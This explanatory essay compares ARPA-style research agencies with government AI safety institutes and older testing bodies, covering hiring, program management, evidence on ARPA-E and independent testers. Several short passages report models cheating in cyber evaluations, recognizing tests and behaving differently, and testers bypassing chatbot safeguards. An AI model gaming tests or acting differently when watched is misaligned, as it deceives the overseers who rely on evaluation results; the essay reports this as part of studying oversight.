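# What government AI safety institutes can learn from ARPA-style research agencies

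## What ARPA-style agencies and government AI safety institutes do

An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder that hires experts for a few years and gives them authority to design research programs, choose projects and manage them closely. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958 and now calls DARPA. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, does or funds safety research and advises officials. It usually has no power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023.

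ARPA-style agencies and AI safety institutes both need technical people who are hard to hire under ordinary civil-service rules, and both work in fields that move faster than most of government. The institutes could therefore have something to learn from the ARPA design, which has been in use for six decades. Borrowing from it is difficult because the agencies pay people to invent things, while the institutes mostly report on things that companies have already built, and those reports are of little use unless other people trust them.

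### From Sputnik to ARIA

The Defense Department created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957, to spare the United States further technological surprises. The agency first oversaw the American space program while NASA was starting up. From 1960 it turned to risky military technology that private firms would not fund (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018, *Funding Breakthrough Research*). It was renamed DARPA in 1972. By 2018 it had roughly 100 program managers and about $3 billion a year for external research. Historians partly credit it for the internet, the personal computer and the laser.

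Other departments wanted similar agencies. Homeland Security got HSARPA in 2002 and the intelligence agencies got IARPA in 2006. Congress authorized ARPA-E, for energy, in 2007, and it received its first funding in 2009. A health agency, ARPA-H, followed in 2022, and Britain opened its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023. ARIA already works on AI safety. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) names its Safeguarded AI program as the clearest example of government AI safety expertise outside an institute.

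### The four elements of the model

Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E, and their two co-authors advised it. They identified four elements from DARPA and ARPA-E, three of which concern the program manager, whom ARPA-E calls a "program director".

Organizational flexibility is the broadest element. The director of ARPA-E reports directly to the Secretary of Energy, and there are few layers of management between the director and the staff. DARPA and ARPA-E can both hire outside normal federal rules, so they can make offers faster and pay more competitive salaries. Program managers usually serve one term of three to five years. "Other transaction authority" also lets the agencies depart from standard grant and procurement terms, for example on who owns the resulting inventions. Azoulay and colleagues report that DARPA managers can get millions of dollars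 to an investigator "practically overnight".

Program managers design programs from the bottom up. Each manager looks for a gap that neither industry nor other funders are filling and builds a program around it. Leaders may steer this a little through hiring, for example by choosing a geologist in the hope of getting a geothermal program.

The third element is discretion in choosing projects. Most public funders send proposals to a panel of outside experts and rank them by average score. These panels tend to favor proposals that draw the least objection, and there is evidence that they give novel proposals lower scores, which is a problem for an agency meant to fund novel work. DARPA managers can select teams without outside review. ARPA-E, whose subject is more politically exposed, collects reviews but treats them as advisory, so the program director may fund a proposal that reviewers scored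 badly.

Active project management, the last element, means that the agency keeps control of projects after funding them. Program managers set milestones, hear from the teams every quarter, and change budgets, tasks and deadlines as results arrive. By contrast, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds "people, not projects" and lets scientists choose their own direction. Azoulay and colleagues argue that an ARPA-style agency explores through the program manager's choice of what to attempt, even though close control of the projects themselves might be expected to discourage exploration.

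Azoulay and colleagues also propose that the four elements belong together. A manager who can pick controversial projects needs the power to stop the ones that go wrong, and someone good enough to be trusted with picking projects will expect to be able to stop them too. If that is right, a body that copies only one element may get little from it. *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) for officials founding new agencies, is blunter: "cherry-picking the easy ones will not work." Both claims are judgements. Azoulay and colleagues describe the interactions among the elements as unexplored, and the FAS guide advocates creating more ARPAs.

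The evidence that the ARPA model as a whole works is also weaker than its reputation suggests. DARPA's successes are known in hindsight, and an agency looking for one-in-a-thousand ideas cannot show within a few budget cycles whether it is finding them. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one quantitative analysis that used an ARPA agency's internal program data.

They say the model should fit work that meets three conditions. The work needs a practical mission with measurable goals, which in their view probably rules out an aim like revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain. The technology should exist but be little explored, so that effort can still improve it a great deal. And private firms should face some obstacle to bringing good ideas to market, such as the cost of building demonstration plants in energy.

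### One program from hiring to close

ARPA-E is the clearest example of how this works in practice. Suppose it hires a battery researcher as a program director on a 36-month contract. The researcher's first task is to create a new program by visiting laboratories and companies, holding workshops, and finding a bottleneck that targeted funding might remove.

Program managers at ARPA-style agencies test their ideas against a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. The first question in the list, which FAS reproduces, is what the program is trying to do, stated without jargon. Later questions cover how people do it today, who would care if the program succeeded, what the risks are, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show success. At ARPA-E, the program director then pitches the idea to the agency's leaders, who accept it or send the director back to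 explore further. Approval can take up to 18 months, half the director's contract, which is why most directors create only one program.

A good program has a firm numerical target. ARPA-E's 2010 GRIDS program on grid electricity storage would fund only concepts with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below the cost of storage at the time. The industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark.

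An approved program receives a budget. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, it is $30 million, enough to give ten teams $3 million each. Teams apply, outside reviewers comment, and the director chooses ten proposals, not necessarily those with the highest scores. Directors often want technologies that complement or compete with one another, so that the program does not depend on a single approach. They may also introduce an academic group to a company that could one day sell the result.

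Projects typically run for three years. Each quarter the teams report progress and the director responds. Plans change often, and ARPA-E has extended budgets and timelines more often than it has cut them. But a team that misses major milestones is far more likely to lose its funding than one that meets them. During the project, the director is also supposed to line up people who can take the technology further, such as investors, manufacturers, and perhaps a regulator whose rules stand in the way. ARPA-E has a "tech-to-market" team to help with this, although the National Academies committee concluded in 2017 that the agency should rethink that effort.

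If approval comes at month 18 and the projects last 36 months, the work ends around month 54, a year and a half after the director's contract does. Unless ARPA-E renews the contract, someone else finishes the program. The program may produce a working prototype, a community of researchers who now know one another, and a buyer, or it may lead to a well-documented dead end, which the agency regards as a normal outcome.

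### What an AI safety institute does

Araujo and colleagues described the institutes as they stood in October 2024. They counted those of Britain, the United States and Japan as the "first wave" and found that each was a technical government body with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, small compared with a ministry, and without regulatory powers. The EU AI Office does some of the same work but also enforces a law, so it belongs in a different category. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory power helped the first institutes because it spared them the procedures and politics that come with binding decisions.

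The study sorted the safety institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involved evaluation. The research consisted mostly of practical studies of model behavior and safeguards. Work on standards ranged from drafting voluntary guidance to giving evidence to formal standards bodies. The institutes also cooperated with companies, academics and other governments.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, testers ask a model hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. Other evaluations give the model a task and software tools. The UK institute, AISI, has run seven models on two "cyber ranges", or practice networks, to see how far each could get through a multi-step attack. Its testers also attack safeguards, looking for prompts that get a model to give help it should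 refuse. The usual subjects of evaluations are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction.

The results of these tests depend on how they are set up. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the whole field appears to be moving. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score can therefore be too low because the tester allowed too little computing, or too high because the model found a shortcut. Anyone using the score has to rely on the institute to notice either problem.

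Pre-release access is a developer's permission for an institute to test a model before the public can use it, while there is still a chance to fix a problem or delay the launch. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Such access has depended on developers' agreement. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports that some companies had not cooperated with the UK institute's attempts to test their models, though the institute denied these reports. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. By June 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

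That same month President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download the files. The US center has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro.

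By late 2026 the British and American bodies no longer closely matched the 2024 description, and they had become less alike. UK AISI still tests models and regularly publishes findings, but it now also funds outside research. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend and had £27 million from the institute and its partners.

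The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American center's parent agency, lists the center's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and helping with voluntary standards. The center also has to assess foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, though the last of these is closer to promoting companies than to testing models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that the June order assigned classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities to other agencies, namely the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

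Some of the center's work happens outside government. The company Scale built DualChem, a set of test problems for judging AI risk in chemistry, through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is less clear how much of its own work the center still makes public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives a person attempting a task. That guidance covers how to test, so it doesn't show whether the center still publishes test results.

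### The changing names

The institutes' names have changed often, which can confuse readers of older documents. The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute, with the same initials, in February 2025.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He presented this as a break with the past, saying that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in ExecutiveGov).

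CAISI then became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name was in use by October 12, 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The change follows a wider federal decision to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The word "safety" no longer appears in either title, though Australia's newer institute still uses it and "AI safety institute" remains the usual name for such bodies.

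### The two kinds of body side by side

The two kinds of organization overlap somewhat, since UK AISI gives grants and ARIA funds research on AI safety. But DARPA does no research in-house, whereas an institute that could not run tests itself would have trouble judging anyone else's. The larger difference is in the consequences of failure. Azoulay and colleagues observe that in a portfolio of long-term, high-risk investments, a single success can justify many failures. In testing, a correct report on one model does not help people who relied on a mistaken report about another. This contrast is an inference, since the 2018 study covers only research funding and predates the first AI safety institute by five years.

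| | ARPA-style agency | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | Outside: companies, universities and laboratories under contract | Largely in-house, with some grants and partnerships |
| Main product | A technology, usually a prototype | A finding about a model, or guidance on how to test one |
| Who relies on it | Whoever might adopt the technology, after trying it out | Officials, developers and the public, who often cannot repeat the test |
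| What an error costs | Money and time, which another project's success may repay | False reassurance or a false alarm about a model, and less trust in later findings |

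## The case for running a safety institute like an ARPA

Little published work argues directly that an AI safety institute should copy the ARPA design, so supporters have to combine research about ARPA agencies with what institute staff say about working in government. They argue that an institute needs special hiring rules, technical leads with real authority and direct access to top officials, because an ordinary government office would hire too slowly and decide too late to be useful.

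### Speed and scarce experts

In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026), Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), said that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it. AISI has found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If an institute takes half a year to hire a tester, the ability it wanted to study in one company's closed model may by then be in an open-weight model that anyone can download.

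Speed also matters for individual tests. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws. UK AISI released its findings on the model six days after the announcement. An office that had to clear each new test with a committee would struggle to work that quickly.

There is also no settled way to test AI systems. *Our First Year*, a late-2024 account by Ilott and Leung, UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes evaluations as "a new science" in which no single test is enough. If officials were as wary of novel tests as review panels are of novel research proposals, an institute would keep using familiar tests after they had stopped being informative. This is an inference, since the evidence on panels comes from research funding.

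Authority lets a program manager change course when a field moves fast. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that he spent $10 million or $12 million over four years on older language-processing software for finding causes and effects in text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the software with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well or better on the first pass. He counts this as a technical failure because he had not seen the change coming. But he was able to make the switch because DARPA managers have broad latitude once their leaders approve a program. Someone with less authority might have had to defend the old system for another year.

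Pay is harder to fix. The New York Times reports that many UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that the institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000. No plausible exemption from civil-service rules would close that gap. Among other things, an ARPA-style agency offers control over a program and experience that helps people get senior jobs later. Former DARPA managers named by Azoulay and colleagues include a university chancellor and the founder of the Xerox PARC laboratory. A safety institute can also offer work on unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company can.

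Good staff may also help a safety institute get access to companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill. ARPA agencies similarly rely on researchers to show program managers unpublished and sometimes confidential work, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that researchers will stop bringing new ideas to an agency that handles this work carelessly. A developer has more reason to give access to testers who can keep a secret and find faults worth fixing. UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and they report the faults they find to the companies to fix.

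The case for direct access to top officials is simpler. A warning about an unreleased model is most useful before the release, and every layer of management between the tester and a minister delays it.

### Why the elements may only work together

Azoulay and colleagues give a reason to think that copying only the easiest part of the ARPA model, perhaps higher pay, would disappoint. They borrow the idea of complementary practices, which the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied to manufacturing in 1990. Two practices are complementary when adopting one raises the return to adopting the other.

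Take discretion in choosing projects and active management of them. Let V be the value of an agency's work, with the first number in the brackets showing whether it uses discretion (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the second whether it manages actively. The practices are complementary if

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

Discretion in choosing projects helps an agency more if it also manages them actively. This is plausible for research, because an agency that can stop failing projects loses less by choosing risky ones.

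Staff expectations also matter. If an institute uses special pay rules to hire a leading researcher but sends each of the researcher's decisions to a committee, the researcher might soon leave.

Practices can be complementary even when adopting only one of them helps. Suppose an agency's work is worth 10 with neither active management nor discretion, 11 with active management alone and 20 with both. The two practices are complementary whether discretion alone raises the value to 12 or lowers it to 7, but copying discretion alone does harm only in the second case. Azoulay and colleagues claim only that mixing and matching would be "less effective" than adopting everything, and they offer this as a hypothesis, writing that the elements "may comprise a bundle".

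DARPA's history gives some reason to doubt a strict version of the model, because the agency has not always managed its projects closely. In the 1960s and again in the 1990s it issued broad calls for ideas and backed good people, while directors in the 1970s and 2000s insisted on milestones and "go/no-go" reviews. The computer network that grew into the internet dates from the 1960s, when management was looser. This is weak evidence, because teams had to report quarterly throughout and nobody knows what tighter control would have produced. Changing one feature at a time would be a better test. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that ARPA agencies vary the length of directors' terms, the frequency of reviews, the duration of projects and the level of funding.

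The ARPA model may also depend on the task. Elliott says that people involved in HSARPA, the Homeland Security version, blamed much of its failure on the lack of a clear mission, which left staff unsure which risks to take. AI testing only partly meets Azoulay and colleagues' conditions. It is new enough to improve a great deal, and companies have little reason to pay for an independent body that reports their faults. But UK AISI's stated mission in 2024 was to give governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI, and progress toward that is much harder to measure than progress toward storing electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour. An institute that wanted ARPA-style programs would need narrower goals, such as a test that predicts, to within a stated error, how much an AI model will help a novice with a dangerous task.

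### What ARPA-E's awards produced

Most of the quantitative evidence on the model comes from ARPA-E, partly because it is one of the few agencies of its type to disclose the patents from its projects, as *People, Places & Things* (2026) notes.

The best-known study is Goldstein and Narayanamurti's *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018). The department divides most of its research between basic science and applied technology, and Goldstein and Narayanamurti wanted to know whether an agency that ignored the division would do better. They looked up the publications and patents that resulted from nearly 4,000 awards the department made in fiscal years 2010 through 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. ARPA-E awards were significantly more likely than similar awards from the rest of the department to produce both a publication and a patent.

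The working-paper version, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2017), put the odds at least five times higher. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, restated this as "five times more likely", which is not the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of ordinary awards produced both, odds five times higher would mean that about 9% of ARPA-E awards did. If 20% of ordinary awards did, the ARPA-E share would be about 56%, less than three times as high.

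Anna Goldstein had also run a related analysis for the committee that reviewed the agency. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) compares ARPA-E with the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds applied work:

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
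| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and longer than the Office of Science's. After Goldstein adjusted for these differences, the type of recipient and the year, awards from both led to publications at the same rate. ARPA-E's awards still led to more publications than EERE's, and their odds of producing at least one patent were three times as high. So ARPA-E seems to have produced more inventions without producing less science.

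There are several reasons for caution. The three offices have different missions, and a basic-science office does not set out to produce patents. ARPA-E treats patents as a mark of success, so its program directors may encourage teams to file them. Its projects took four years on average to yield a patent, and most were not yet four years old. The agency may also have picked teams that would have done well anyway.

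Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues tried to deal with the last problem in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (2020). They compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with other young American clean-technology firms, in a sample of 1,287 companies. From 2011 to 2014, the 25 filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of firms with the same age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment. The comparison group included applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but then rejected. These rejected applicants patented no more than other firms, which suggests that the agency was not just attracting unusually inventive applicants.

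Goldstein and colleagues still could not rule out that program directors had spotted something in the winners that the data did not capture. A defender of the ARPA model could accept this, since spotting promising teams is a large part of a program director's job. But it would mean that the directors' discretion, rather than their active management, explained the winners' success, and the study cannot separate the two.

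The 25 startups did not clearly turn their patents into business success. They did better than the rejected applicants, but Goldstein and colleagues found no significant difference between them and similar firms in venture capital raised, survival, or the chance of being bought or listed on a stock exchange. With so few companies, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect on venture capital could be anywhere from a 30% reduction to a fivefold increase.

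Averages like these also don't show whether an agency produces transformational inventions, which is the purpose of the ARPA model. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the National Academies committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency with that aim. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of no ARPA-E success on the scale of DARPA's.

The evidence applies mainly to a safety institute's research. It moderately supports the idea that expert managers with wide authority get more new ideas out of public money, and an institute needs new ideas for tests and safeguards. None of these studies measured whether an organization's findings were correct, which is the most important thing when an institute reports on a model.

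### The "startup in the government"

UK AISI has gone further than most government bodies toward working like an ARPA. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it after a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development had surprised even them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who cofounded the institute and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments need their own technical expertise to act responsibly in such a new and fast-moving field.

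The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government". Ilott and Leung use nearly the same phrase and add that there was "no playbook" for such a body. Neither account mentions DARPA or ARIA, so the institute may resemble an ARPA only because it faced the same problems.

The hiring rules are the clearest similarity. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, offers between £65,000 and £145,000 and places the post outside the government's standard pay framework for digital jobs. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to a civil-service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but some posts require security clearance,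 which usually requires at least two years' residence in Britain.

By mid-2026 UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October the government announced another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate. The American center was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. UK AISI also has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, and in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing.

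The institute's access to top officials is good but partly informal. It is formally a directorate of the science department rather than a distinct agency like ARPA-E, but it advertises "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and its directors published a letter to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). For a time Leung was the link, as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both jobs at the end of September and remains as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser but did not say whether that person would also work at the institute.

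Other parts of the ARPA design are missing. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", but the August advertisement for a technical programme manager sets no end date. The job has almost the same name as one at DARPA and carries a good deal of responsibility, but it lacks an ARPA manager's power to decide. UK AISI's manager helps researchers define their questions, tracks progress and clears obstacles. The successful candidate should have the confidence to "recommend" that failing work stop, and should influence colleagues through "competence and service, not authority or process".

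The largest difference is that UK AISI does much of its research itself. It also gives grants, but its own employees build the practice networks, write the test suites and attack the models. DARPA can manage with so few layers of management partly because it relies on outside teams. A DARPA manager who loses faith in a project can end a contract, but a UK AISI team leader who ends a project has to reassign colleagues and may lose people who understand a test that the institute will need again. Ilott and Leung say the first test suites took thousands of hours to build.

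The British institute's record suggests that a testing body can get a lot out of flexible hiring, money and access without handing each program to one person, so the ARPA elements may not work only as a bundle. The institute has the special pay and the access but lacks the program managers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has been "highly effective". They cite dozens of vulnerabilities found before models were released, testing tools that other organizations have adopted, and its success in bringing technical experts into government. However, they have no similar institute to compare it with, and the American center is too small to serve as one.

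## The case for a standing, impartial testing body

Someone who doubts the ARPA comparison might argue that a safety institute needs stable methods, permanent staff and independence from anyone with a stake in the results. A minister deciding whether to worry about a new model usually cannot rerun the tests, so a report helps only if the minister can trust its writers, another team could repeat their work, and scores are comparable from year to year. Few people have made this argument about AI safety institutes at length, so it rests mostly on the record of older testing bodies.

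Comparing results over time is hard. Suppose an institute gives a model a fixed computing budget and the model solves 30% of a set of tasks. A year later, a new model gets ten times the budget and solves 60%. Since UK AISI has found that larger budgets change measured capability, the institute can't tell how much of the rise came from the model. It could rerun the old model with the new budget, but only if the developer still offers that model and someone on the staff knows exactly how the first test worked.

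Permanence is also a weak point of the British institute. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that ministers created it without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months, and that nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Rost rates its accountability "adequate", partly because it publishes evaluations and testing tools. But Rost rates its power to correct AI systems "failing", because it can't compel changes to a model and developers can withdraw access at any time. Rost acknowledges that others could reasonably rate it differently.

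### Inventing tests and running them

Azoulay and colleagues' three conditions (measurable goals, a young technology and obstacles to private firms) can help identify which parts of an institute's work suit the ARPA model. Measurable goals are numbers that a manager can track for a whole program and for each project in it. They explain the youth of a technology with an "S-curve", in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly with more effort, then slowly again as the easy gains run out. The ARPA model suits technologies at the bottom of the curve and is a poor fit for extending established ones. They illustrate the obstacles to private firms by contrasting energy with pharmaceuticals, where a small company can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a larger one.

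Inventing new evaluations meets these standards fairly well. Models can often recognize a test, with up to 80% accuracy according to Rost, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A program could set the measurable goal of reducing that accuracy to chance. The methods are also young. Evaluators can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The market obstacle is only partial, since developers and contractors such as Scale already build tests. But a company with a good test of weapons knowledge may be unable to publish it or sell it widely, much as secrecy can stop a defense firm from reusing what it builds for the military.

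Running an established evaluation fits the ARPA model less well. Its goals are easy to measure, because an institute can count the models it tested and the days it took, and check how closely repeated runs agreed. But the ARPA model suits young technologies, and people value an established test because it stays the same. An expert hired to find breakthroughs would have little to do. Private provision is also difficult because companies have little reason to publish bad news about their own products, and an ARPA-style agency doesn't know how to remove that obstacle. ARPA-E looks for a company or investor to take a project over, but if an institute handed its tests of a company's models to that company, the conflict of interest would return.

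If the same conditions apply to testing as to research funding, an institute can learn more about its routine work from bodies that already judge other people's products than from ARPA-style agencies.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of American weapons. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over badly tested equipment, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, under realistic combat conditions. The director approves the test plans, can send observers, and judges the results.

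The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the Pentagon from making a final decision to take a major weapon beyond limited early production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defense committees in Congress must receive the report in "precisely the same form" as the Secretary of Defense did. The secretary may attach comments but cannot change the text. The manufacturer's employees may take part in the tests only in roles they would also fill when the weapon is used in combat.

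The law also protects the director's position, though less firmly. Section 139 of the same title, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the president to choose a director on fitness alone, without regard to party. The president may dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director can see all the department's relevant test records, can speak to the secretary without anyone's permission, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons.

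Those officials have often complained that the director's demands cause delays and raise costs. *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the 454 programs the director oversaw in fiscal years 2010 through 2014. The armed services named 42 that they believed had led to significant disputes, and GAO studied ten of them in depth. It found that the director generally had valid concerns in all ten, and that the disputes in three had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Resolving the disputes over the F-35 fighter and a new version of a destroyer was associated with hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. So independent testing seldom delayed a weapon much. But weapons programs run for years, and even a short dispute would matter to a developer planning to release an AI model next month.

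The legal protections did not stop the office from shrinking. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered immediate changes, citing "redundant" functions that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons.

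GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on a contract with the federally funded research center that managed the data.

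The office then pulled all of its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Officials feared that adversaries could exploit the reports with AI, according to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Section 139 requires an unclassified version for Congress but does not explicitly require the office to publish it, although the lawmakers who signed Warren's letter argue that Congress always intended publication.

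The law therefore protected the wording of findings better than it protected the office's staff or public access to its work. In December 2025 Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office. The August 2026 letter argues that the Pentagon still does not do so.

### Accident investigators and crash tests

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department's own regulators. The board has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to one party. It issues recommendations but cannot regulate anyone. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

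When the NTSB investigates a plane crash, the manufacturer can supply engineers to help establish the facts, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. A similar arrangement might suit AI, because a safety institute investigating an incident would need help from the developer, which knows its own system best.

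The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after one to two years. It can issue urgent recommendations in between. The same approach might work for AI incidents, but if a full explanation took two years, the model concerned would often be out of use by then.

The board's independence looks less secure than it did. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But a Supreme Court decision in June may leave such protections with little force (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). As of August, the board was also set to fall to three members unless a new member joined by early October (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*).

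Crash testing by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies much less on the independence of the people in charge. NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation, and its head answers to the secretary. Its star ratings are credible mainly because of how it tests cars. It buys them from dealers, so that a manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one, and contract laboratories crash them under published procedures. In the main frontal test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour. A manufacturer that doubts the result can buy another car of the same model and repeat the test.

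An AI safety institute can copy only part of this. Downloading an open-weight model is the closest equivalent to buying a car from a dealer, but unreleased models have no equivalent. Publishing the exact test is also riskier for an institute. A carmaker that designs for a published crash test usually makes the car safer in that kind of crash, but a developer that trains a model on an institute's questions may raise its score without changing the ability or safeguard the questions were meant to measure.

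NHTSA can rate a new car quickly because it has already settled the test. Changing the test is slow. The agency proposed adding four driver-assistance technologies to the program in March 2022 and did not make a final decision until November 2024. Changing the test also creates a problem for buyers, who cannot compare stars from before and after NHTSA toughened its ratings for the 2011 model year.

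### An endowed body outside government

The Pentagon's experience might lead supporters of impartial testing to look outside government. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a freestanding AI research institute with its own endowment. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, but presents the plan as a personal view.

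The proposal draws on how other institutions failed. The US government repurposed its AI Safety Institute within 18 months. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, even though it was influential and still had funding. Wallsten argues that groups that depend on industry money drift toward whatever their funders can agree on.

Wallsten proposes that AI companies and foundations put about $250 million into an irrevocable trust to fund an institute. The institute would spend roughly $12 million a year, just under 5% of the endowment, to support 14 resident scholars indefinitely. Donors would get no board seats and no veto, and the institute would be kept away from Washington and Brussels. Its scholars would choose their own questions instead of working under program directors, which is close to the opposite of the ARPA design.

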